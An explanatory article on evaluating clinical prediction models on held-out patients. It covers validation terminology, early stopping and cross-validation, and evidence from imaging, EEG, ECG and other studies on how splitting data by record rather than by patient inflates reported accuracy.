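# Evaluating clinical prediction models on held-out patients: patient-level splits, small test sets and early stopping

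## What does a score on held-out patients measure?

A clinical prediction model takes data about a patient, such as age, symptoms, blood tests or a scan, and returns the probability of a medical outcome. Diagnostic models estimate the probability that a condition is present now. T-MACS, for example, estimates the probability of a heart attack in patients who arrive at an emergency department with chest pain. Prognostic models estimate the probability of a later event, as EuroSCORE does for death in hospital after major heart surgery. Doctors use such estimates to decide whom to refer, test or treat. According to Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024), in *TRIPOD+AI statement*, a guideline for reporting this research, thousands of prediction models appear every year. Very few enter routine use. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, attribute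 this partly to small samples and incomplete reporting, but more fundamentally to the fact that models are often not evaluated fairly.

### Why a score on the training data is too good

Developers build a model by adjusting its parameters until its outputs match the known outcomes of a group of patients, the training data. Scoring the model on those same patients usually gives too favourable a result. *On Leakage in Machine Learning Pipelines* (Sasse, Nicolaisen-Sobesky and colleagues, 2023) gives an extreme case. A nearest-neighbour classifier stores every training example and gives each new case the label of the stored example most like it. If the developers test it on its own training data, the stored example most like each case is the case itself, so the classifier scores 100 per cent whether or not it is useful for new patients.

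Most models fit some accidents of the sample along with the real patterns, even though they do not store the data itself. Statisticians call this overfitting. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues measured its effect with data from CRASH-2, a clinical trial with 20,207 injured patients, of whom 3,089 died within 28 days. They gave a regression model 14 predictors, ten of them pure noise, and fitted it to 500 random samples at each of several sizes between 200 and 10,000 patients. They measured performance by the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that the model gives a random patient with the outcome a higher risk than a random patient without it. The AUC is 0.5 for a coin toss and 1 for a perfect model. The model fitted to all the patients reached 0.815. In the small samples, the AUC on the training data ranged from 0.7 to just under 1 and averaged well above 0.815. The excess became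 negligible only in very large samples, larger than most medical data sets.

The correction can matter even when it looks small. *Targeted validation* (Sperrin, Riley and colleagues, 2022) cites a model for muscle injuries in elite footballers whose score on the same scale fell from 0.64 to 0.59 after an adjustment for overfitting. Chance scores 0.5, so the model lost more than a third of its apparent advantage over chance.

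### Training, validation and test patients

The remedy is to hold some patients back from training. In a hypothetical study of 200 patients, some have a disease and some do not. Each patient contributes 50 short recordings, for instance of the voice or the heartbeat, making 10,000 in total, and all 50 recordings from a patient carry the same label. The researchers assign 120 patients (6,000 recordings) to a training set, 40 (2,000) to a validation set and 40 (2,000) to a test set. No patient has recordings in more than one set.

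*Data Set Terminology of Deep Learning in Medicine* (Walston, Seki and colleagues, 2024) traces the usual definitions of the training, validation and test sets to a 1996 text by the statistician Brian Ripley. Researchers fit the model's parameters on the training set. They use the validation set to choose between versions of the model, such as neural networks with different numbers of units. They use the test set only to assess the finished model, so they should score the test patients only after making their last choice about it.

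One of those choices is when to stop training. A neural network learns in repeated full passes through the training set, called epochs. After an epoch, the researchers can save the current parameters as a checkpoint and score it on the validation set. With early stopping, they end training when the validation score stops improving and keep the checkpoint that scored best. They have then used the 40 validation patients' recordings to choose the model, even though the training algorithm never fitted any parameters to those recordings.

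A single split leaves only 40 patients for the final score. K-fold cross-validation makes fuller use of the data. With five folds, the researchers divide the 200 patients at random into five groups of 40. They train a model on four of the groups (160 patients) and score it on the fifth. They repeat this, training a new model from scratch each time, until every group has been the test group once. The estimate is the average of the five scores. For small and moderate data sets, Collins, Dhiman and colleagues prefer cross-validation, or the related bootstrap (which draws repeated samples from the same patients, with replacement), to a single split. They think a split leaves too few patients to build the model and too few to test it.

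Five-fold cross-validation, however, scores five temporary models, so the average score measures the procedure for building models rather than a single finished model. If the researchers also use these scores to choose between settings, the average for the chosen setting will tend to be too high. Nested cross-validation is designed to prevent this by choosing the settings in a separate inner loop.

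### What the score counts

"Performance" can refer to many quantities. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) examine 32 of them using ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Their data came from 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour (an "event").

Counting correct and incorrect predictions requires a threshold that converts probabilities into classifications. At a threshold of 10 per cent, ADNEX classified 414 of the 434 women with malignant tumours as high-risk and 296 of the 460 women with benign tumours as low-risk. Accuracy is the share of all patients classified correctly, here 710 out of 894, or 79 per cent. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share classified correctly among patients with the outcome (95 per cent for ADNEX) and the share among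 patients without it (64 per cent), which gives 80 per cent. The two measures are similar here because the two groups are nearly equal in size. For a disease that affects 5 per cent of patients, a model that classifies everyone as healthy has an accuracy of 95 per cent and a balanced accuracy of 50 per cent.

The AUC does not depend on a threshold. For ADNEX it was 0.91, so in 91 per cent of all possible pairs of one woman with a malignant tumour and one with a benign tumour, the first had the higher estimated risk. Because the AUC depends only on this ranking, Van Calster and colleagues point out, dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would not change it, although even the women at extreme risk would then fall below the threshold for advanced surgery. Such an error can be detected by checking calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If a model is well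 calibrated, about 20 in every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20 per cent have the disease. ADNEX did less well on calibration than on the AUC, with 23 per cent more malignant tumours than its probabilities implied.

All these figures are estimates from a limited number of patients, and a confidence interval shows how precise they are. The interval is a range calculated from the test data. If the study were repeated many times, a stated share of the intervals, usually 95 per cent, would contain the true value. The interval for the AUC of ADNEX was 0.89 to 0.93.

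### Two meanings of "validation"

In machine learning, "validation" means the tuning step before the test, but in medicine it usually means the test itself. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2020), in *Inconsistency in the use of the term "validation"*, checked 201 papers on deep learning for diagnosis from medical images. They found that 118 used the word for tuning only, 74 for testing only and 9 for both. Walston and colleagues describe a prominent 2016 paper on diabetic eye disease, in the medical journal JAMA, that used "validation set" for the final test data. A later replication used the term for the tuning data.

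The ambiguity matters because a "validation accuracy" may be a true test result or the score the researchers used to pick their model. Guidelines have responded by avoiding the word. Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti (2024), in *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)*, recommend "tuning", "internal testing" and "external testing", while the TRIPOD+AI guideline uses "evaluation". Cao, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *AI and Machine Learning Terminology in Medicine, Psychology, and Social Sciences*, report that the confusion persists. The term "external validation" is also well established in the clinical literature, where it means testing a finished model on patients from another place or time. The 40 validation patients in the hypothetical study are not used for this.

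### The quantity of interest

The researchers already know the diagnoses of their 40 test patients. Those patients matter because they stand in for others who have not yet come to the clinic. What a study ultimately seeks is the expected performance of the model on new patients from the population in which doctors will use it. Call this quantity θ. If the measure is accuracy, and the study combines each patient's recordings into one verdict, θ is the probability that the model classifies a new patient correctly. The test score is an estimate of it:

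estimate of θ = correct verdicts ÷ number of test patients

This estimate is right on average if the test patients are a random sample from the population of use and had no influence on the model or its selection. The TRIPOD+AI guideline of Collins and colleagues similarly recommends that no participant appear in both the training and the evaluation data, and that the evaluation data represent the population of use.

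A random split of the 200 patients can meet the second condition, but it meets the first only for patients like those the study recruited. Sperrin and colleagues illustrate this with T-MACS, a model that originated in Manchester. If a hospital there wants to use it, the relevant test is on that hospital's patients, and results from elsewhere add little. If a hospital in London becomes interested, it needs a new test, even though the model's parameters have not changed. According to *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, performance differs because patient populations and measurement procedures vary, and both change over time. Even a faultless split therefore gives an estimate of θ for only one population.

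### Bias and imprecision

If researchers repeated their study many times with fresh patients, each score would differ from the true θ by some error. The method is biased if these errors do not average out to zero, and imprecise if they scatter widely around their average. The mean squared error equals the square of the bias plus the variance. In the small CRASH-2 samples, the training-data scores were both biased and imprecise, since they were too high on average and ranged from 0.7 to nearly 1.

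A test set with too few patients gives an imprecise score. Suppose that θ is 80 per cent and that the study gives one verdict for each of its 40 test patients. The expected number of correct verdicts is 32, with a standard deviation of √(40 × 0.8 × 0.2), or about 2.5 patients. That is more than 6 percentage points, so a score of 75 or 85 per cent would be ordinary. The score is not biased in either direction, and a larger test set reduces the scatter, though slowly. André, Heitz and colleagues (2026) explain in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* that the width of a confidence interval typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of independent test cases. To halve the width, the researchers would need 160 test patients instead of 40.

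Bias has other causes, and the most important here is data leakage. Sasse and colleagues use the term for "illegitimate" information that enters the training process. Somewhat more broadly, it covers any information that reaches the model, or influences the choice of model, during the evaluation but would not be available in real use. Sasse and colleagues describe a study that reported 91 per cent accuracy in predicting suicidality in young people from brain images. It was retracted because its method of selecting input features had allowed leakage.

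A record-level split causes leakage. If the researchers shuffle the 10,000 recordings instead of the 200 patients, nearly every patient will have recordings in both the training and the test set. The model can then do well on the test set by identifying the patient instead of the disease. Wilimitis and Walsh (2023) also warn about this in *Practical Considerations and Applied Examples of Cross-Validation for Model Development and Evaluation*. A new patient has no recordings in the training set, so the model loses this advantage in clinical use.

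Early stopping also biases the reported score if researchers compute it on the validation set, the same patients they used to decide when to stop training. They kept the checkpoint that scored best on those patients, and part of that score is luck. A score from a test set that played no role in the decision does not have this bias. The bias is likely to be larger when the validation set is small, because its scores fluctuate more and the best one depends more on chance.

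Collecting more data of the same kind does not remove a bias, and an ordinary confidence interval does not reveal it. With a record-level split, the hypothetical study would test on 2,000 recordings instead of 40 unseen patients. A formula that treats those recordings as independent would give a narrow interval around an inflated score.

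## Why does splitting by record inflate accuracy?

With a record-level split, a model can get the diagnosis right by recognising the patient. *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (Saeb, Lonini and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with four imaginary people and a single measurement, walking speed. Two are healthy and walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second. The other two have Parkinson's disease and walk at 0.6 and 0.2. Each person always walks at the same speed and contributes ten records.

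Suppose the model learns a cutoff speed and classifies anyone faster as healthy. With a patient-level split, the researchers train it on three people and test it on the fourth. It classifies the fastest and the slowest walkers correctly. But when they hold out the healthy person who walks at 0.4, the cutoff that best fits the other three lies between 0.6 and 1.0, so the model wrongly diagnoses Parkinson's. When they hold out the patient who walks at 0.6, the cutoff falls between 0.2 and 0.4, and the model misses the disease. The accuracy is about 50 per cent, no better than chance.

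With a record-level split, nine of a person's ten records may be in the training set while the tenth is in the test set. A test record of 0.4 metres per second then matches nine training records, all labelled "healthy", and nobody else walks at that speed. A model that can store the four speeds is therefore 100 per cent accurate. Even the single cutoff would score 75 per cent, because it is tested on the same four people it was fitted to.

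The score would still be 100 per cent if the people at 1.0 and 0.2 were the patients and the other two were healthy, so it does not depend on any effect of Parkinson's disease. Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*, call this problem identity confounding and call each person's pattern in the data a "digital fingerprint".

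In the hypothetical study, a record-level split in the same proportions as before would let the model train on about 30 of each patient's 50 recordings, each labeled with the correct diagnosis. Removing names and patient numbers would not stop the model from recognizing a patient whose voice or heartbeat is distinctive.

### A simulation in which the true error is known

Real measurements vary from one occasion to the next, so Saeb and colleagues also simulated people whose records differ. They generated each feature of each record from the equation

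y = aβ + bu + cv + dε

- β is the diagnosis, +1 for a patient and −1 for a healthy person. With a = 0.5, the two groups differ by 1 on every feature.
- u is the person's own deviation on that feature. It stays the same in all of that person's records, and b sets how much people differ from one another.
- v is fresh noise in every record, and c sets how much one person's records vary.
- ε is an offset for the feature that everyone shares, with d = 0.1. It does not help to tell either people or diagnoses apart.

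The values of u, v and ε come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The term bu is the fingerprint. If b = 2 and c = 0.5, the squared difference on a feature between two records from the same person averages 2c² = 0.5, because the records differ only in v. For records from two people with the same diagnosis, the average is 2b² + 2c² = 8.5. A difference in diagnosis adds only (2a)² = 1, so the average for two people with different diagnoses is 9.5. A record is therefore usually much closer to the same person's other records than to anyone else's, sick or healthy, and a model that has trained on those records can copy their label.

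A new person has no label in the training set for the model to copy. Even a model built with perfect knowledge of the two groups would classify a single ten-feature record correctly with probability Φ(a√10 ÷ √(b² + c²)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In this example that is 78 per cent.

Saeb and colleagues simulated groups of 4 to 32 people, half of them with the disease, with 100 records per person. They varied b and c between 0 and 2. They split the data in half, either by person or by record, then trained random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, on one half and tested them on the other. Because they controlled the equation, they could also generate data for ten new people and measure each model's true error on them.

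The patient-level estimate was close to the true error and followed it as the number of people changed. The record-level estimate was far too low, and almost half the papers in the literature review relied on estimates of this kind. When b and c were both small, the disease effect dominated and both splits gave low errors. Raising b alone sharply increased the patient-level error but, with few people, barely changed the record-level error, because the training set already contained everyone's value of u.

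The gap was largest in the smallest groups and narrowed as the researchers added people, but it did not disappear. Saeb and colleagues explain that people are harder to tell apart in larger groups. Each additional person's records fall within the same range of feature values, so a record is more likely to be close to those of another person, who may have the other diagnosis.

Chaibub Neto and colleagues found a similar trend in voice recordings from mPower, a smartphone study of Parkinson's disease. They randomly reassigned the diagnoses among the participants, so that a model could learn only identity. With 22 participants, a record-level split still typically gave an AUC of about 0.95. The AUC tended to fall as the group grew to 42 and then 240 participants. But the minimum number of recordings per person also fell, from 100 to 50 to 10, so the number of people may not explain the whole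 decline.

The gap can also narrow because the patient-level score rises. Cavallo, Romeo and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying the signature of prospective motor control in children with autism*, recorded 1,600 movements of 40 children reaching for a bottle, 20 with autism and 20 without. With a record-level split, their model separated the two groups with 100 per cent accuracy, both when they trained it on only four children and when they used larger groups. With a patient-level split, accuracy was at chance with 4 and 10 training children, 61 per cent with 20, and 75 per cent in the full analysis. The extra children gave the model more examples of how autism affects movement, without making individual children harder to identify.

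In such small groups, a low patient-level score partly reflects having too few people to learn from, which is relevant to the objections to patient-level splits in *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al*. But too little training data cannot explain the perfect record-level scores. A model that Cavallo and colleagues trained to predict which child had made a movement was also right 100 per cent of the time.

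Their results also show that a record-level split can lead researchers to choose a worse model. When they chose the model's settings with a record-level split and then tested the model on children it had not seen, accuracy was 58 per cent, which they could not distinguish from chance. Choosing the settings with a patient-level split gave the 75 per cent accuracy.

### The activity-recognition experiment

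Saeb and colleagues also compared the two splits on real data. Thirty people had carried a smartphone while sitting, standing, lying down, walking, and going up and down stairs. The data set has 10,299 records, or about 343 per person, and each summarises 2.56 seconds of movement in 561 features. The researchers trained random forests to classify the activity and repeated the procedure 100 times with new random selections.

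With a patient-level split and only two people, each model trained on one person and had an error rate of 27 per cent on the other. The error rate fell to 9 per cent with all 30 people in two folds, and levelled off at about 7 per cent with 30 folds, when each model trained on 29 people. With a record-level split, the error rate was 2 per cent with two people, and adding people or folds did not change it significantly. Anyone relying on the 2 per cent figure would expect less than a third of the errors the model makes on a new user.

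This gap likely arises because the model has trained on how each person in the test set walks or sits. Identity confounding in its simplest form cannot explain it, because every volunteer performed all six activities, according to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's page for these data, *Human Activity Recognition Using Smartphones* (2012). A model given only the identity of the person carrying the phone would be right about one time in six.

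Near-duplicates probably contribute too. The recordings are cut into overlapping windows, and documentation for an updated version of the dataset at the UCI Machine Learning Repository lists a 50 per cent overlap. At that overlap, neighbouring records share half their raw signal, and a random split will often put one in the training set and the other in the test set. Saeb and colleagues did not measure these effects separately, so their experiment is better evidence that record-level splits inflate accuracy than that identity is the cause.

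### What the size of the inflation depends on

Identity confounding requires several records per patient, a label that is constant or nearly so within a patient, features that identify the patient, and a model flexible enough to use them. A simplified calculation shows how these combine. Suppose the model recognises the patient in a share q of the test recordings and copies the correct label. On the remaining recordings it does as well as it would on those of new patients, with accuracy θ. The expected score is q + (1 − q)θ, which exceeds θ by

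inflation = q(1 − θ)

In the autism study, the model could identify every child (q = 1) and its patient-level accuracy was 75 per cent. The formula gives an inflation of 25 percentage points, which is the gap Cavallo and colleagues observed.

If each patient contributes only one record, the record-level and patient-level splits are the same, and the model cannot recognise a test patient from training. If the label changes within a patient, recognising the patient helps less. A patient who has symptoms in half of the recordings is as easy to identify as any other, but identifying the patient does not show which recordings have symptoms. The inflation may then come only from the model having learned how that particular patient shows symptoms, as it probably does with the activities.

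Medical data often identify people very well. Packhäuser, Gündel and colleagues (2022), in *Deep learning-based patient re-identification is able to exploit the biometric nature*, trained a network to decide whether two chest X-rays came from the same person, and it reached an AUC of 0.994. *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI* (2026) examines five pretrained models that convert brain scans into lists of numbers. None of the models was trained to identify patients, but the numbers could still be used to re-identify them.

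A person's records can be identifiable even when their average values, such as average walking speed, are the same as everyone else's. Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures*, simulated 20 people whose features were unrelated to disease. When each person had a different average, a record-level split gave an AUC of 0.89. When people had the same average but each person's successive records resembled one another, the AUC was 0.80, compared with 0.57 for a patient-level split. Differences in how much each person's values varied also produced identity confounding.

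How far a model exploits such patterns depends partly on how well it can memorise individual cases. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, measured this with duplicated rows in a collection of 2,047 data sets. At a duplication rate of 10 per cent, the inflation was smallest for naive Bayes, a very simple classifier, followed by logistic regression. It was largest for decision trees of unlimited size, at about three times the naive Bayes effect on a standardised scale. These figures do not apply directly to different records from one patient, because Roth studied copies of the same row.

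A linear model can be flexible enough, however. Datta and Miranda Soberanis (2026), in *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning*, used one to detect Parkinson's disease in 195 voice recordings from 32 people. The AUC was 0.892 with a record-level split and 0.693 with a patient-level split. They also predicted disease severity in 42 patients with about 140 recordings each. They scored these predictions by R², which is 0 for a model that always predicts the average and 1 for perfect predictions. R² was 0.105 with a record-level split and −0.037 with a patient-level split, so for new patients the model was no better than guessing the average.

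Age contributed most to these severity predictions, and it differs between patients but not between one patient's recordings. Although a linear model cannot memorise 42 people individually, it can fit the way age and severity happen to be related among them, just as the single cutoff could fit the four walkers. A record-level split then tests the model on the same people. A random forest did even worse on new patients, with an R² of −0.483, so the linear model did not fail simply because it was too crude to find the real pattern.

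Because of the factor 1 − θ in the formula, inflation is largest where the disease is hard to detect. When Chaibub Neto and colleagues added a strong disease effect to their simulation with similar successive records, the AUC was 0.97 with splitting by record and 0.95 with splitting by patient, even though the records still contained the fingerprints.

Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues (2024), in *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models*, found the same pattern in brain scans of several hundred young people. They duplicated 20 per cent of the participants, so that copies could fall on both sides of the split, and measured the correlation between predicted and actual values. For age, which the scans predicted well, the correlation rose only from 0.80 to 0.84. It rose from 0.30 to 0.44 for scores on a reasoning test, and from 0.01 to 0.29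 for attention problems, which the scans did not predict without the duplicates.

A small difference in accuracy can mean a large difference in the error rate. Li and Oluwadare (2026), in *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification*, trained four neural networks to distinguish three types of brain tumour in 3,064 image slices from 233 patients, each of whom had only one type. Balanced accuracy was 92 to 95 per cent with a patient-level split and 3 to 5 points higher with a record-level split. In all four networks, this increase reduced the shortfall from 100 per cent by more than half.

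Li and Oluwadare also tried to isolate the cause by keeping the test slices fixed and replacing some training slices from other patients with slices from the test patients, matching the tumour types. In four comparisons at full exposure, this raised balanced accuracy by 0.2 to 5.9 points, but only one increase remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Slices from one patient share anatomy, tumour position and scan conditions, and the experiment could not show which of these the networks had used.

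## How large is the inflation, and how common is the error?

Evidence on the size of the inflation comes from experiments and reviews. In the experiments, researchers train the same models on the same data twice and change only the split, so the difference between the two scores measures the effect of the split. Reviews compare published papers that used different splits, but those papers also differ in their models, their patients and how carefully the work was done, so a gap in average scores can have several causes. Only reviews, however, can show how many papers contain the error.

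### Brain scans

Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification*, trained three image-recognition networks to tell people with Alzheimer's or Parkinson's disease from healthy controls. They took the eight most informative horizontal slices from each person's MRI scan, and the networks classified each slice separately. They ran the procedure twice with nested cross-validation, once keeping each person's slices together and once dividing everyone's pooled slices at random. The table gives the range across the three networks in the share of test slices classified correctly.

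| Data | Patient-level split | Record-level split |
|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's, OASIS (100 patients, 100 controls) | 66–69% | 94–99% |
| Alzheimer's, ADNI (100 patients, 100 controls) | 66–70% | 95–97% |
| Parkinson's, PPMI (100 patients, 100 controls) | 47–48% | 94–96% |
| Parkinson's, Versilia (17 patients, 17 controls) | 43–54% | 93–98% |
| Alzheimer's, ten random subsets of OASIS (17 patients, 17 controls) | 54–57% | 99% |
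| OASIS with randomly assigned diagnoses (200 people) | 49–53% | 94–96% |

Yagis and colleagues put the inflation at 29 to 55 percentage points on the first four data sets, but across all three networks it ranged from 25 to 55. The highest figure comes from the small Versilia data set, where one network scored 43 per cent on new people. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and with 34 people a score of 43 could easily arise by chance, so about 7 of the 55 points may be noise.

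The last row of the table is the clearest evidence of the cause. For this row, the researchers assigned the diagnoses at random, as Chaibub Neto and colleagues did with the voice recordings, and gave all eight slices from a person the same label. With a patient-level split the networks did no better than guessing, but with a record-level split they still scored 94 to 96 per cent. A model can therefore score in the mid-nineties on a record-level split without having learned anything about the disease.

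When the researchers cut the OASIS data from 200 people to 34, accuracy on new people fell by about 12 points, as expected with less training data. The record-level score stayed at 99 per cent for one network and rose to 99 per cent for the other two, so anyone relying on it would conclude that the models did at least as well with a sixth of the patients.

Hon and Khan had reported 96 per cent accuracy on the same 200 people, and their released code contains a slice-level split. With similar networks, Yagis and colleagues reached about 97 per cent when they split by slice and 66 per cent when they split by person.

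Their gaps might have been smaller with better models. Several of the networks overfitted heavily, classifying all their training slices correctly but scoring below 70 per cent on new people. The researchers acknowledge that reducing this overfitting might have raised the patient-level scores. They also cite a larger study by Wen and colleagues, with 666 ADNI participants, in which balanced accuracy was 79 per cent with a patient-level split and 100 per cent with a record-level split. That gap of 21 points is smaller than theirs, though the scores come from validation data.

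### Brain and voice recordings

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Researchers usually cut a recording of several minutes into segments of a few seconds, which gives them many records per person. In *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG*, Brookshire, Kasper and colleagues (2024) tested two published network designs, each with both a segment-level and a patient-level split.

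The first network had to distinguish 49 people with dementia due to Alzheimer's disease from 49 people who complained of memory problems but had no measurable impairment. Each person contributed up to 150 two-second segments of EEG. Accuracy was 99.8 per cent with a record-level split and 53.0 per cent with a patient-level split. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the patient-level result was 43.1 to 64.8, so the network may have done no better than chance. The design came from a study of Parkinson's disease, and Brookshire and colleagues deliberately did not tune it, so the 53 per cent is a poor guide to how well EEG can be used to detect Alzheimer's disease. But the lack of tuning does not explain the gap between the two accuracies, because the same untuned design was used with both splits.

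The second network classified 1.5-second segments by whether they contained an epileptic seizure. The data covered 47 seizures in 14 patients, with equal amounts of seizure and seizure-free recording from each patient. Accuracy was 79.1 per cent with a record-level split and 65.1 per cent with a patient-level split. Since the label varied within each patient, Brookshire and colleagues suggest that the network learned what seizures look like in each particular patient, or that segments of the same seizure fell on both sides of the split.

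They also cite evidence of identity confounding from other kinds of data. Tougui and colleagues found it in voice recordings, with both random forests and support vector machines, another standard type of classifier. In the Parkinson's voice recordings described earlier, the split changed the AUC by about 0.2, which gives an idea of the size of the effect. Tampu and colleagues found strongly inflated accuracy in optical coherence tomography, which images tissue such as the retina in cross-section.

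### Blood pressure, blood cells and tissue samples

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity, and some researchers hope to use it to estimate blood pressure without a cuff. Mousavi, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating blood pressure from the electrocardiogram*, tried this with 124,427 ECGs, each 30 seconds long, from 7,412 people. They described each ECG by 280 features, including the person's age, and trained separate models for men and women, all based on decision trees.

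The correlation between estimated and measured blood pressure was between 0.29 and 0.38 with a patient-level split, and between 0.56 and 0.65 with a record-level split. For systolic pressure in men (the higher of the two numbers in a reading), the average error was 11.8 millimetres of mercury with the patient-level split and 9.9 with the record-level split. Always guessing the average of the training data gave an error of 12.3, so the ECG reduced the error for new patients by about half a millimetre. Mousavi and colleagues concluded that an ECG alone cannot reliably show a person's blood pressure. The record-level scores would have made that conclusion much harder to reach.

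However, the researchers also changed how many recordings they used per person. They used at most six in the patient-level runs and all of them in the record-level runs, and one person had contributed 3,689. People with so many recordings are the easiest to recognise and also make up a large part of a record-level test set, so the gap reflects both the split and the limit on recordings.

The gap was much smaller in a study of leukaemia. Albzour (2026), in *A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models*, used 10,661 images of single blood cells from 73 people, an average of 146 per person. A pretrained network converted each image into a list of numbers, which two standard classifiers used to separate leukaemia cells from normal ones. One classifier had an AUC of 0.920 with a record-level split and 0.880 with a patient-level split, and the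 other had AUCs of 0.916 and 0.878.

Both classifiers did worse on images from 28 other people, with AUCs of 0.744 and 0.781. These AUCs were 0.10 to 0.14 below the patient-level scores, a drop two to three times as large as the effect of the split. Splitting by patient had therefore removed only the smaller source of optimism.

In pathology, researchers cut the image of a tissue sample into many small tiles. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025) reports that Bussola and colleagues found performance estimates rose by up to 41 per cent when tiles from one patient were in both the training and test sets. Ebbert and Della Corte tested seven large networks pretrained on tissue images. They used 2,770 tiles from nine prostate biopsies, each from a different patient, and trained a simple classifier to distinguish benign tissue from several grades of cancer. Accuracy was 72 to 80 per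 cent when the classifier was trained and tested on tiles from the same biopsy, and 47 to 60 per cent when it was trained on eight biopsies and tested on the ninth.

The two cases differ in more than the split, because the classifier trained on one biopsy in the first and on eight in the second. Still, the comparison shows how strongly the tiles reflect the biopsy they came from. From the same numbers, a classifier could identify a tile's biopsy 81 to 90 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent by guessing.

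### The two eyes of one patient

Most of these data sets contain many records per person, but retinal photographs usually come in pairs, so a random split of the photographs can expose a model to at most one other picture of a test patient. In *Eye-Specific Supervision and Fellow-Eye Leakage Audit for Multi-Disease Binocular Fundus Recognition*, Ullah, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) measured how much that picture helps. Their data came from 3,332 patients, and the network assigned each eye to one or more of eight categories, such as glaucoma, cataract or normal.

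An ordinary comparison would give each split its own test set, and one test set might happen to contain easier patients. Ullah and colleagues avoided this by scoring both models on the same eyes. They began with 500 test patients whom the first model had never seen, and divided them into two groups:

- For 362 "exposed" patients, they added the left eye to the training set of a second model and kept the right eye for testing. To keep the training set the same size, they took out 362 left eyes of other patients.
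- For 138 "unseen" patients, they kept both eyes out of training.

If researchers randomly assign 70 per cent of all photographs to the training set, about 70 per cent of test eyes will come from patients whose other eye is in the training set.

The second model should beat the first only on the exposed patients if it benefits from having seen their other eye, and on both groups if it is simply a better model. Averaged over three repetitions with different random divisions, the second model's AUC was 0.925 on the exposed eyes, against 0.913 for the first model, and 0.911 on the unseen patients, against 0.915. The advantage from exposure was therefore about 0.012, or 0.016 after allowing for the second model's slightly worse result on unseen patients.

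The effect is too small for this experiment to establish firmly. The difference on exposed eyes was positive in all three repetitions, between 0.010 and 0.014, but all three drew on the same 500 test patients. The researchers give a significance test for only one repetition, and the difference there was not statistically significant (p = 0.17). Another common shortcut, training the network with each patient's diagnoses copied to both eyes even when only one was diseased, had a larger effect. It lowered the AUC on new patients by 0.027.

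### Why the gap ranges from one point to more than fifty

The studies cannot be ranked exactly because they use different measures. A gain of 0.04 in AUC is not the same as 4 points of accuracy, and neither converts into a correlation. Still, several of the differences between their results are large enough to be worth explaining.

One influence on the size of the inflation is the room for improvement, which is the factor 1 − θ in the earlier formula q(1 − θ). When Yagis and colleagues retrained the VGG16 network completely, its accuracy rose from 66 to 97 per cent on the OASIS data, a gap of 31 points, and from 47 to 94 per cent on the Parkinson's data from PPMI, a gap of 47 points. Yet q, the share of test records in which the model recognises the patient, is about 0.9 in both data sets. The Parkinson's gap was larger because the network could not detect Parkinson's disease at all, which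 left more room for improvement.

The same arithmetic explains why a record-level score is such a poor guide to a model's quality. Suppose that a model in the hypothetical study recognises the patient in 90 per cent of the test recordings. If its accuracy on recordings from new patients is 70 per cent, it will score 97 per cent with a record-level split. If it does no better than chance on new patients, it will score 95 per cent. A moderately useful model and a worthless one would get almost the same score, as the OASIS networks did with real and with random diagnoses.

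The gap also depends on whether the label is constant within a patient. It was 47 points in the EEG study of Alzheimer's disease, where the label is constant, and 14 in the seizure data, where it varies. In the retinal data, labels are only partly constant within a patient. Among the diseases recorded there, 53 per cent of cases affected only one eye, so the diagnosis of the left eye is often wrong for the right one.

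The inflation also depends on how many records each patient has and how similar they are. A slice of a brain scan closely resembles adjacent slices from the same scan, and an EEG segment comes from the same five minutes as more than a hundred others. An eye has only one counterpart, which is a mirror image. The number of records alone does not determine the inflation, since the leukaemia data had 146 images per person and an inflation of only 0.04.

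Albzour suggests that the figure is so small because the pretrained network stayed fixed and could not adapt to the look of individual patients. The gap might be larger for networks retrained on the images. The study did not test this, but the brain scans allow a rough check. Yagis and colleagues used two versions of VGG16. They retrained one completely and retrained only the last layers of the other. The partly fixed version had the smaller gap on all four original data sets, which fits Albzour's explanation, but its gaps were still 25 to 46 points. Fixing most of a network evidently gives little protection when the records identify people well, so the leukaemia result probably has other causes too. One may be that cells from one person resemble each other less than slices of one brain do.

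### How many papers make the error

Saeb and colleagues found record-level splits in 28 of the 62 papers they reviewed in 2017, or 45 per cent. The share appears to be higher in EEG studies. Brookshire and colleagues collected 63 papers, all published since 2018, that used deep learning to detect neurological or psychiatric conditions. Only 17 clearly kept all of each person's segments on the same side of the split. They listed 39 as splitting by segment, three as using both methods in different analyses, and four as unclear.

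Some of the 39 papers may have split correctly without saying so, because the reviewers counted a paper as splitting by segment if it described segments and did not mention keeping each person's segments together. Sixteen of the 39 dealt with seizures, where the experiment found a smaller inflation. A few of those built a separate model for each patient, meant for use on the same person whose recordings it was trained on. The search was also not exhaustive. Even so, a reader of a paper in this field should expect a record-level split unless the text rules it out.

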